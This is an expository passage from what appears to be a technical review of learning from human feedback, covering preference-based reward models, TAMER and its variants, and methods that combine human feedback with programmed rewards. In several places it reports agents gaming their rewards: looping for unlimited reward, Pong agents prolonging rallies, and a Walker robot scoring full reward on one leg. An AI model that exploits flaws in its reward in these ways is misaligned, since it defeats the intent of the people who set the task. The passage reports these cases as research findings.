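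The problem arises because the comparisons don't determine the zero point. In the robot example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. A learned model could give them 1.5 and −0.5 instead, since adding 1.5 to both changes no predicted comparison between equally long clips. Stepping away and back then gives a total reward of 1. Without discounting, the agent can collect unlimited reward by stepping back and forth without reaching the goal, like the virtual dogs that stayed outside the house. A shift in the other direction makes the reward for every step negative. That suits a task with a goal, but in a task that should continue indefinitely, it makes the agent end the attempt as soon as it can.

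Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 training runs on small grids with simulated answers. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the result matched their prediction, which was based on whether the best loop had a positive or negative total.

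One remedy is to let clips run on after the task has ended, with a reward fixed at 0 for each extra step. This gives the model a reference point and moves the highest value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Taking the action with the highest learned advantage avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest. But this works only if people judge by regret. If the model has learned a true reward instead, an agent that chooses actions this way will ignore rewards beyond the next step.

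### Training the policy without a reward model

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed the reward model and trained the policy directly on the comparisons. Their method, CPL, uses a version of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. In that version, the best policy and its advantage are two forms of the same quantity:

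A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

Here α sets how much the agent values variety. Since regret is minus the sum of these advantages, the policy's own probabilities can take their place in the preference formula. With α and the discount factor set to 1, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = π(first clip) / [π(first clip) + π(second clip)]

where π(clip) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in that clip. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the person's choice.

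Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the person's preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.2. It gives the actions in the other clip probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.4. The probability of the person's choice is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, and the loss is 1.10. If training changes the products to 0.4 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The policy is now more likely to do what the person preferred, and training it took no reward model or reinforcement learning. The zero point is no longer a problem either, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so an arbitrary constant can't be added to them.

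With a limited number of comparisons, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some favour actions that appear in none of the clips. Hejna and colleagues therefore gave the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which lowers the loss for policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. When the policy received exact positions and the data contained one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat a method with a reward model on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same kind of comparisons, the two methods did about equally well. CPL trained 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter as many parameters. However, a simulated trainer made the comparisons according to regret, the rule that CPL assumes people follow.

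Results with real people were mixed. CPL was tested on four sets of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. It did much better than the reward-model method on one set of hopping data (109 against 89) and much worse on one set of walking data (48 against 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who labelled the walking data followed a fixed set of rules that did not match regret. Because there were few human comparisons, they also trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label more pairs. The recordings come from D4RL, a benchmark on which agents can score well even with an incorrect reward, according to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

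Other direct methods have done less well. *PAWS* (2026) reports that one of them, DPPO, averaged a 13 per cent success rate on ten simulated arm tasks with 50 comparisons, and 14 per cent with 500.

CPL learns from a fixed set of recordings, whereas SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, collects new clips as the policy improves. People compare each pair of clips several times, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the share of answers favouring each clip into a difference in value. If 73 per cent favour the first clip, its value is about 1 point higher than the other's. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, in proportion to the difference. In most settings on simulated robots, SP3O beat three other methods that use no reward model, and its lead grew as the tasks got longer. Its drawback is that people have to judge every pair several times.

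## Does training on feedback match training on reward?

Researchers usually test this on a task that already has a programmed reward. They train one agent on feedback, with the reward hidden, and another on the reward, then score both on the reward. This comparison favours the reward-trained agent, which was trained on the same measure used to score it. It also excludes the tasks that most need feedback, because those have no programmed reward to score against.

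"Better" can mean that a person spends less time, that the agent needs less experience, or that it ends up with a higher score. The best-known comparisons differ on all three:

| Study | Method and task | Human time | Agent's experience | Final score next to training on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | TAMER, Tetris | Feedback during about five games | Three games to reach its usual level | Far below the best methods |
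| Warnell and colleagues | Deep TAMER, Bowling | 15 minutes | About 18,000 steps | Higher |
| Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons, simulated robots | 700 answers, or 35 to 60 minutes | About the same as with the reward | Nearly equal |
| Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons, Atari games | 5,500 answers, or about five hours | 50 million steps, the same as with the reward | Mixed |
| Lee and colleagues | PEBBLE, simulated robots | None (1,400 simulated answers) | About the same as with the reward | Equal |

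TAMER and Deep TAMER learn from very little experience, but a person has to watch nearly all of it. Training with a reward model requires a person for only a small part of the time, but the agent still has to practise for about as long as it would with a programmed reward.

### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues made a controlled comparison on a grid of 8 by 5 cells, the one on which their Q-learning agent kept avoiding the end of the trial. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another corner on the same edge without entering the six cells in between. The researchers trained Q-learning, TAMER and COACH agents, each with three kinds of simulated feedback:

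- Task feedback was the programmed reward: +5 for arriving, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 for anything else.
- Action feedback also gave +1 for each step that an optimal policy would take.
- Improvement feedback was the advantage of each action under the agent's current policy, calculated from the task reward.

They ran every combination 99 times, with up to 100 attempts per run, and stopped any attempt that reached 1,000 steps:

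| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Best | Sometimes failed to learn | Poor without an eligibility trace, reasonable with one |
| Action | Poor | Best, by a small margin | Good |
| Improvement | Poor for most of the training, and 14 per cent of runs still failed after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, and 29 per cent of runs never improved | Best |

For each kind of feedback, the algorithm designed for it did best. Feedback from the same trainer could therefore seem almost as good as a programmed reward or much worse, depending on how the algorithm interpreted it. COACH was the best at learning from feedback it wasn't designed for, but with task feedback it needed a trace with a decay rate of 0.9 and still learned more slowly than Q-learning.

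The main results were medians, which can hide failures. With improvement feedback, TAMER's median came close to COACH's after about ten attempts, even though more than a quarter of the TAMER runs hit the 1,000-step limit every time.

A program supplied all the feedback, after every step and without mistakes. To calculate the advantage, it used the agent's exact policy and the long-run value of every action, which no human trainer knows. The experiment therefore shows how each algorithm performs with its ideal trainer.

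The TAMER results are also somewhat doubtful, because the paper prints TAMER's update as adding α × *f* to the predicted rating, without first subtracting the old prediction from *f*. Under that rule, repeated praise raises the prediction without limit, whereas in ordinary TAMER it levels off at the trainer's rating. If the researchers ran the update as printed, the 29 per cent failure rate is weaker evidence against ordinary TAMER.

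### Marks against practice in the battle game

Judah and colleagues compared feedback from real people with a programmed reward in their battle game. The score is the winning side's remaining hit points (the game's measure of health), negative if the enemy wins. After 500 practice battles, an agent trained only on the reward scored −7.4 on one map and 12.1 on the other, a narrow defeat and a narrow win.

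Ten people who had never used the system then trained two agents each, one on each map. One agent learned only from their marks on recorded battles, in a 30-minute session. The other also practised on the reward between rounds of marking, and its session lasted 60 minutes to allow for the practice. The table shows how many of the ten users reached each score:

| Score | Marks alone | Marks and practice |
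|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 9 | 8 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

(The paper gives a total of 6 for marks and practice at a score of 50. Its own counts for the two maps are 2 of 4 users and 6 of 6, which add up to 8, and its text agrees with those counts.)

Using marks alone, all ten users trained agents that outperformed the reward-trained agent, and at least nine did so using marks and practice. They also needed much less time than the reward-trained agent's 500 battles took.

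Marks alone did slightly better, which is odd because the other agent could also learn from the reward. Judah and colleagues think the waiting partly explains this. Users of the marks-only system saw the effect of their marks almost at once, and most gave nearly twice as many. Users of the other system may also have marked less carefully after getting frustrated with practice that seemed to ignore their earlier marks. But with the total corrected to 8, the difference is only one or two people at any score, so it could easily be chance. The maps were also unevenly split, with six people using marks alone on the first map and four on the second.

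To test practice without the waiting and frustration, the researchers reused marks that people had already given. They chose the best and the worst user of the combined system on each map and trained new agents on those users' marks, averaging over five runs:

| Map | Source of marks | Number of marks | Score without practice | Score after 100 practice battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None (reward alone) | 0 | −231 | −79 |
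| First | User 3 | 115 | −96 | 93 |
| First | User 4 | 33 | 160 | 161 |
| Second | None (reward alone) | 0 | −211 | −34 |
| Second | User 1 | 36 | 21 | 88 |
| Second | User 2 | 91 | 64 | 119 |

Practice clearly helped here, most of all where the agent trained on marks alone had lost. The number of marks was a poor guide to their value. User 4's 33 marks were enough to train an agent that won easily, while the agent trained on User 3's 115 marks lost until it had practised. The scores are for the best policy found so far, so they could not fall with more practice.

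The reward-trained agent was fairly weak by today's standards. Its policy was a simple weighted combination of 27 features that the researchers chose by hand. They report that it generally did better in this game than Q-learning and another policy-gradient method, but a deep network with far more training might have beaten most of the users' agents.

### Fast learning and a low ceiling

In the battle game, the reward-trained agent was still barely winning when the experiment ended. In Tetris, reward-trained agents had thousands of games to improve. Knox and Stone asked nine people to train TAMER agents, treated their first two runs as practice and reported the third. They compared the results with published figures for agents trained on the number of lines cleared:

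| Method | Lines per game by the third game | Lines per game at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, but after 3,000 games the genetic algorithm cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER ever had. The last two methods in the table, which search directly for a good policy by trying many candidates, showed no improvement in their first 500 games.

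More human time would probably not have closed the gap. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not make the agent play any better. Knox and Stone had expected an agent's performance to be limited by what its trainer could tell it. Their simple linear model for predicting ratings may also have limited the agent, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

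TAMER's early lead is slightly less impressive than it looks in the table. A rejected version of the relational method reached about 42 lines by its third game, before getting worse. The TAMER trainers had also practised on two earlier agents, and the table does not count those games.

The two methods' results were closer in Mountain Car. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 attempts, and the researchers again left out each person's first agent. The reward-trained agents used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the policy the agent follows. Knox and Stone tuned one version to perform best over three attempts and another to perform best over 20.

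On average, TAMER agents beat the first version of Sarsa throughout. They beat the second version for the first five attempts and did about equally well after that. The five best trainers produced agents that beat both versions throughout, while the five worst produced agents that did somewhat worse than the second version. The four trainers with no computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. Tuning each version of Sarsa took fifty or more rounds of trial runs, which the learning curves do not include.

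Whether fast early learning or better final performance matters more depends on how much harm a mistake does. A program can play 3,000 games of Tetris with almost no harm, but Knox and Stone give the example of a self-driving car, which should not learn by crashing into barriers.

### When the reward comes late

TAMER is more likely to reach a higher final score when the programmed reward is sparse, meaning the agent rarely receives any. In the Atari game Bowling, the score changes only after the ball reaches the pins, many steps after the throw that decided the result. Warnell and colleagues had nine people train agents using Deep TAMER, then compared those agents with two methods that learned from the score, Double DQN and A3C. Double DQN is a version of Q-learning with a deep network, and A3C is an actor-critic method that ran 16 copies of the game in parallel.

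After 15 minutes, neither reward-trained method had learned anything useful. That is very little time for such methods, but even published agents trained for 50 to 100 million steps had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270. Deep TAMER passed the trainers' average score after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. All nine agents at least matched the people who trained them, and six did better.

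The 15 minutes don't include the unrecorded 10-minute practice session each trainer first had with the agent, or the pre-training of Deep TAMER's encoder. The paper doesn't mention a pre-trained encoder for the reward-trained agents. The trainers' own average came from only two games each. Still, none of this explains why the other methods did badly after millions of steps.

A later experiment suggests that the delay was the main difficulty. *GUIDE* used a modified version of Bowling in which the agent chooses three numbers for each roll: where to start the ball, when to steer it and in which direction. It immediately gets the number of pins knocked down as its reward. Fifty people with no training in the task gave the feedback. A continuous version of Deep TAMER now did about as well as agents trained only on the reward, and agents trained on both feedback and reward did only slightly better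 than either.

Feedback doesn't always have the advantage when rewards are sparse. The same 50 people trained agents for two harder tasks, finding treasure in a maze and catching an opponent that hides there. The agent saw only the parts of the maze it had explored. It received +10 for success and −1 for every step, and each attempt at finding treasure lasted at most 15 seconds. With ten minutes of feedback from the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests, *GUIDE*'s combination of feedback and reward succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than the reward alone and up to 50 points more often than Deep TAMER.

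Feedback alone therefore seems to have done worse here than even a sparse reward, although the two largest gaps may come from different tasks. One possible reason is that Deep TAMER does not plan ahead. A trainer watching someone explore a maze may not know which turn leads to the treasure, so the rating for a turn cannot fully reflect its long-run value.

When people's feedback helped, it seems to have done so partly by getting the agent to explore. After two minutes of training on the treasure task, agents with feedback uncovered the maze faster than agents without it. This difference largely disappeared by the end of training, once the reward-trained agents had also learned to explore. The combined method reached the reward-trained agents' level of success in half the time.

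The trainers who scored highest on tests such as mentally rotating a shape tended to produce the best agents. The paper reports a correlation of 7.522, which must be a mistake because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

### Beating a carefully designed reward

An expert can make a sparse reward easier to learn from by adding rewards for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. For the two maze tasks, *GUIDE* trained some agents on a shaped reward, which they earned for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer to it. *GUIDE* treated these agents' performance as an upper bound for training on human feedback.

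Ji and Chen exceeded that level in both tasks, using the 50 people's existing ratings. Their method turns each person's ratings into comparisons between moments less than about five seconds apart. It assumes that a person's standards change little in that time. A separate reward model learns from each person's comparisons. All 50 models then vote on which of two clips is better, and a final reward model learns from the votes.

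This is among the strongest results for feedback from real people, because the comparison was with a reward that experts had designed to be easy to learn from. However, the pooled model used more than eight hours of human feedback per maze task, with each person contributing ten minutes. The agents also received the sparse reward while people rated them, then trained on the learned reward for another 50 minutes.

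Without voting, the results depended on who gave the feedback. Reward models based on one person's comparisons did better than *GUIDE*'s original method in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 trainers with the best test scores. Across all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than the original method in the treasure task. Pooling everyone's feedback into one training set did worse than voting in the two maze tasks, perhaps because people had given conflicting ratings to similar behaviour.

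### Simulated robots and 700 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on comparisons between clips in eight simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pole to running on four legs. Agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the reward in all eight tasks, although they improved less steadily. Human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as those of a simulated trainer that always preferred the clip with the higher reward.

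The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned considerably better from human answers than from simulated ones. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The programmed reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for learning than people's choices. This suggests that people can shape rewards better than a simple formula can, at least when told what to look for.

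Agents trained on 1,400 answers from the simulated trainer did slightly better than agents trained on the reward itself, even though every answer came from that reward. The researchers attribute this to the learned reward being better shaped. A robot that has just pushed off may earn most of its programmed reward a moment later, when it moves forward. A clip of the fast movement often includes the push, so the reward model rewards both. The agent then gets credit for the push immediately and does not have to work out that the push led to the movement.

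Several details make these results less general than they look:

- The agents trained on human feedback had one run per task, while the other curves averaged five runs. A lucky or unlucky run could account for some of the differences.
- An author gave the feedback for two of the tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. The other trainers were contractors who did not know the tasks or the algorithm.
- The standard versions of these tasks penalise the robot for using large forces at its joints. People can't see those forces in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty.
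- The contractors' instructions were close to a description of the reward. For Hopper, they had to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break ties.

The last two points matter most. The experiment shows that people can convey a known goal through comparisons when everything relevant to it is visible. It is less informative about tasks where people must decide for themselves what counts as good, or where a robot can do harm that doesn't show on video.

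### Mixed results in Atari games

The Atari games were harder for the same method. The researchers first used a simulated trainer, which showed how much information the comparisons could carry when every answer was correct:

| Game | Result with simulated comparisons |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider and Pong | Matched or came close to training on the reward, even with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest and Qbert | Came close in the end, but learned more slowly |
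| Space Invaders and Breakout | Improved a great deal but never caught up |
| Enduro | Struggled, as did the agent trained on the reward |

In most games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated comparisons, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback was less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, so that many answers covered the same stage of training. The results come from a single run per game.

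Human feedback did best in the racing game Enduro. An agent scores by passing other cars, but one that drives at random rarely passes any, so it gets little reward to learn from. The simulated trainer had the same problem, because it could prefer a clip only if it had a higher score. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their feedback beat the one trained on the game's reward with the same algorithm, and did about as well as one trained on that reward with a different algorithm, DQN.

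Human feedback did worst in Qbert, a game in which a character changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them. The agent never got past the first level. Short clips of this game can be confusing, so people may not have been able to tell which of two was better. The contractors had played each game for five minutes beforehand, but each clip they judged lasted less than two seconds, and they had to ignore how the agent had reached its position.

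A reward model can also be wrong about situations that its trainers have not judged, whereas a game's scoring rules stay the same in every situation. One test used only comparisons collected at the start of training. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they kept up extremely long rallies by repeating the same moves. Asking for comparisons throughout training reduces this problem, but people then have to remain available until the agent has finished learning.

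### PEBBLE and the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with soft actor-critic, the algorithm it builds on, trained on the true reward. They used a simulated trainer and averaged ten runs. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched the reward-trained agent at running with Cheetah and at walking with both the two-legged Walker and a four-legged robot. It also matched that agent on all six robot-arm tasks they tried.

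The researchers also rebuilt the method of Christiano and colleagues using a more recent learning algorithm, PPO. Even with 2,100 answers, this version did not match PPO trained on the true reward in the three walking and running tasks. The researchers compared each method with the same algorithm trained on the true reward, so the result is not just because soft actor-critic learns faster than PPO.

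At the contractors' pace of three to five seconds per answer, a person would need between one and two hours to give 1,400 answers. If human answers were only half as useful as simulated ones, as in the worst of the earlier robot tasks, the same result might take up to four hours. This is a rough estimate, because nobody trained PEBBLE on these tasks with that many human answers.

Most later benchmarks also use simulated trainers. *SENIOR*, for example, tests its method on six tasks from Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and treats soft actor-critic trained on the programmed reward as the upper limit. A trainer whose answers come from that reward cannot correct a fault in it, and at best can make the same goal easier to learn.

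Even so, a method that learns from preferences can beat one that learns from reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from examples in its input. On Meta-World, a version trained only on simulated preferences consistently beat DPT, an established method with full access to the rewards, which the paper describes as surprising. Since the preferences came from the same rewards, the improvement probably comes from how the network learned, not from extra information in the preferences.

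Learning from recordings is harder for some methods. More comparisons did not always help DPPO. *PAWS* reports that with 500 comparisons instead of 50, DPPO's success at closing a tap rose from 22 to 32 per cent, but its success at sliding a plate fell from 17 to 10 per cent. The recordings for these tests came from agents at four stages of ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. Someone setting up a new task without one would have to get suitable recordings another way.

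Counting answers can also misrepresent how much human time a method takes, because a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gave rating and comparison methods the same number of answers, so the comparison methods needed twice as much watching. Its own rating method still matched or beat them in every environment tested. However, a program supplied these ratings too, and real people may rate clips less consistently than they compare them.

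Finally, the score may not measure what people want. Lee and colleagues found that Walker could earn the maximum reward while walking on only one of its two legs. They tested whether human feedback could prevent this, and after they provided 200 comparisons themselves, the robot walked on both legs. On the benchmark's own scale, that agent could not have scored higher than the one that used a single leg.

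## Can human feedback and a programmed reward be combined?

A programmed reward can score the agent without a person present, but it often arrives too late or too rarely to show which actions mattered. A human trainer can react at once, but makes mistakes, gets bored and eventually leaves. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the programmed reward as poor in information but flawless, since it defines the task. Knox and Stone hoped that an agent using both would at first learn as quickly as TAMER and then keep improving, as reward-trained agents do.

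Feedback can enter an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in several places:

- The reward. The algorithm adds a bonus for actions the trainer likes.
- The value estimate. The algorithm raises or lowers an action's Q.
- The choice of action. The agent learns Q from the reward alone but leans towards actions the trainer likes.
- Exploration. The trainer steers which new actions the agent tries, and the reward decides which of them it keeps.

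The battle-game method of Judah and colleagues combines the two signals in yet another place, the objective that each new policy maximises.

### When a bonus changes the best policy

Adding feedback to the reward is the simplest option, but it can change what the agent should do. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching its charger, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going straight across the room takes two moves and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going along the wall takes three moves and is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If a trainer presses "good" when the robot first moves to the wall, and the algorithm adds 2 to the reward for that move, the wall route is worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1, so the robot learns to take the longer route.

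A bonus can also create a positive reward cycle, like the ones that kept the virtual dogs out of the house. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus without this problem in 1999. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), which is a guess at how good it is to be there. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

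F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the spot by the wall has a potential of 2 and every other state has 0. Moving to the wall earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. The next move earns 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2, which is discounted to −1.8 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so the wall route is worth 8.1 again.

On any route, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting state's potential remains, with a minus sign. Every action value in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action does not change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

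*Robusta* (2021) sets out the theorem's converse. For any bonus that doesn't have this form, there is some task in which every policy that is best with the bonus is suboptimal without it. Such a bonus may still be harmless in the task at hand, but the designer has no guarantee of that.

A potential-based bonus is useful because it gives the agent feedback early. If Φ(s) equalled the value of each state under the best policy, the reward plus the bonus would on average equal the advantage under that policy, and the agent could recognise a mistake after one step. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that, for an agent that keeps a separate value for each state, the bonus has the same effect as starting those values at Φ instead of zero.

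The guarantee for potential-based bonuses assumes that the programmed reward is right. The simulated Walker that got the maximum reward while walking on one leg would still have done so with such a bonus, even if its trainer disliked the gait. Lee and colleagues could correct the gait because they used human comparisons in place of the programmed reward.

Another difficulty is that trainers mostly judge actions, whereas Φ describes states. A potential can also depend on the action, but *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add Φ(s, a) back to its action values when choosing an action. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bonus into a potential of this kind. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can still change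 which policy is best. Their remedy was to reduce the advice's influence to zero by the end of training.

### Eight ways to add TAMER

Knox and Stone were already fading out the feedback in 2010. They took models of two trainers' ratings from their earlier Mountain Car study, one from a typical trainer and the other from the best of the 19. They then tried eight ways of giving each model to an agent that used Sarsa to learn from the programmed reward over 500 attempts:

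| What the agent does with the predicted ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds them to Q only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Highest total reward with both models |
| Sometimes takes the action TAMER would take, less and less often | Second highest |
| Adds them to the reward, with a fading weight | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Adds them to Q both when choosing and when learning | Better than Sarsa alone |
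| Starts Q at a multiple of them | Slight and inconsistent improvement |
| Turns the highest rating in each state into a potential | Hardly any effect |
| Gains an extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | Helped with the best trainer's model, did harm with the typical one |
| Receives them as an extra input | Worse than Sarsa alone |

An example with invented numbers shows how the winning method works. In some position, the agent's estimates are −100 for pushing forward and −101 for reversing, and the predicted ratings are −0.5 and +0.5. With a weight of 10 on the ratings, the totals are −105 and −96, so the agent reverses and observes the result. The weight shrinks by 2 per cent after each attempt and falls below 1 after about 114 attempts. From then on, the agent reverses only if it has learned from the reward that reversing is better.

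The starting Q values also mattered. Sarsa alone did best when every Q started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where each step earns a reward of −1. An action's estimate then falls whenever the agent tries it, so the actions the trainer favoured soon looked worse than untried ones. Nearly all the combinations did better when Q started at about −120, a realistic estimate of the total reward for reaching the top.

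The potential-based bonus may have had so little effect because it kept only the highest rating in each state and discarded which action had earned it. Knox and Stone infer that feedback contains little information about which states are better than others, though they add that people may have adapted their feedback to TAMER, which does not use that information.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested the four best methods again on Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They also varied the weight given to the ratings. The two methods that affected only the choice of action did best on both tasks and worked with a wider range of weights. On the pole task, adding the ratings to the reward as a bonus made no significant difference even at the best weight. Knox and Stone argue that this bonus is meant to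 guide exploration but does so indirectly, by distorting the values the agent learns. Changing the choice of action, they say, guides exploration directly and lets the agent learn accurate values from what happens.

This is good evidence for two small tasks and one family of algorithms. All the methods need a list of actions to compare, and an author trained the only rating model for the pole task.

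### Stepping in during practice

In those experiments the training was over before the agent began to learn from reward. A trainer who can step in at any time needs a different way to set the weight, because one that only fades would ignore late feedback. The 2012 paper therefore ties the weight to where the trainer has recently been active. The agent describes each situation by a set of features, and each feature has a trace, *e*, between 0 and 1. The trace rises when the feature is active during training and decays when there is no training. The weight on the predicted ratings is

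β = c × (Σ eᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ)

where fᵢ is how active feature *i* is now and *c* is the maximum weight. If the active features all have traces of 0.9, the ratings have 90 per cent of their maximum influence. In a part of the task the trainer hasn't touched lately, they might have 5 per cent.

Agents trained this way earned more reward than Sarsa alone on both tasks, though an author was the only trainer and each condition had only three runs, too few for a significance test. Training helped most at the start. Counting only the attempts after training began, agents that had first practised for 20 or 25 attempts did better than agents that started from scratch in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth.

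One of the two methods, letting TAMER choose some of the actions, is awkward for a live trainer. The agent switches abruptly between two policies, and good and bad moves can follow each other so quickly that the trainer can't give clear feedback on either.

### Feedback that is late, missing or cut short

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, brought the idea to neural networks. One network learns Q from the reward using DQN, and a second learns the predicted ratings Ĥ using Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

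α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1. The weight on the ratings, α_h, shrinks by 0.01 per cent at every step, so it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps. Eventually the agent follows the reward alone.

The researchers tested the algorithm with feedback as unreliable as it is in practice. Their simulated trainer gave only +1 or −1. In some tests the feedback came up to two steps late, and the algorithm assumed the wrong distribution of delays, since nobody knows the true one. The trainer also gave no feedback on many steps, and in some tests it stopped giving feedback entirely after 30 attempts. The tasks were an 8-by-8 maze and a taxi game on a 5-by-5 grid, where the agent has to pick up a passenger and take them to their destination.

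Adding human feedback to DQN's reward helped when the feedback came without delay. When it came late, DQN with feedback added did no better than DQN without it, because the feedback was credited to the wrong actions. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was rare, and it stopped improving once the trainer left. DQN-TAMER did best in every setting. It handled the delays because its Deep TAMER component spreads each piece of feedback over several recent steps, and it kept improving after the trainer left because it still had the programmed reward.

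The simulated trainer praised any move that reduced the number of rows and columns between the agent and its goal, even if a wall was in the way. Its feedback could therefore be wrong as well as late, which is another reason to reduce its influence over time.

Arakawa and colleagues also replaced the buttons with a camera. A small robot car explored a physical maze while a neural network classified the facial expressions of the person watching. Happiness counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The classifier confused positive and negative expressions about 15 per cent of the time, but the car still learned the maze. The evidence for this is a video, with no comparison against a car that ignored the faces.

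### Steering exploration

DQN-TAMER compares a handful of actions, so it doesn't work for continuous controls such as a throttle or a steering wheel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, Wout and colleagues, 2019) handles these with directional corrections like those in corrective COACH. The trainer signals "more" or "less", and the agent immediately changes the action it was about to take. DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, then learns from the reward that follows, so it treats a bad correction like any other action that led to a poor result.

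The method has to decide how far to move the action. Its policy network has ten outputs that each propose an action, and the variance of their proposals measures how unsure the policy is. The size of the correction, as a fraction of the control's range, is

0.25 + 0.5 × [policy variance / (policy variance + feedback variance)]

An unsure policy therefore moves by up to three quarters of the range, and a confident one by at least a quarter. Scholten and colleagues argue that trainers point out large errors early on, and that they get frustrated when their feedback has no visible effect. In their experiments, they set the feedback variance so low that corrections stay near the maximum until the ten proposals differ by only about 0.0001.

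A separate network learns from the corrected actions and suggests similar ones when the trainer gives no corrections. The critic compares each suggestion with the policy's own action and picks the one with the higher estimated value. Once the policy's actions are better than the suggestions, the critic stops picking the suggestions.

Scholten and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, driving a car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. With a simulated trainer, it learned faster and performed better in the end than DDPG alone or D-COACH, which learns only from corrections. D-COACH failed when more than 10 per cent of the corrections were wrong, while the combined method was hardly affected. Three people then trained each kind of agent four times, and the results were similar. On the hill task, some agents got worse for a while after an early success,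 perhaps because people thought the job was done and stopped paying attention.

In another test, the simulated trainer knew how to fly the spacecraft but not how to land it. The agent learned to fly from the corrections and to land from the reward, and so outperformed its trainer. But the method does not account for a person's reaction time, and the researchers had not tried it on a physical robot.

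### Returning feedback to the reward

Despite the results of Knox and Stone, several later systems add feedback to the reward, partly because any reinforcement learning algorithm can then use it without changes. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, had a person mark actions and states in recorded Atari games as good or bad. A neural network learned to predict the marks, and the agent's reward at each step became

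game reward + 0.2 × (1 if the action is the predicted best) + 0.1 × (1 if the next state looks good)

A network produces an output even for a screen unlike any it was trained on, so Xiao and colleagues gave theirs ten outputs for actions and ten for states, each trained on a different random sample of the human feedback. If the ten outputs differ too much, the agent gets no bonus. With only one output for actions and one for states, the agent's average score in Bowling fell below a human expert's and varied more than with ten.

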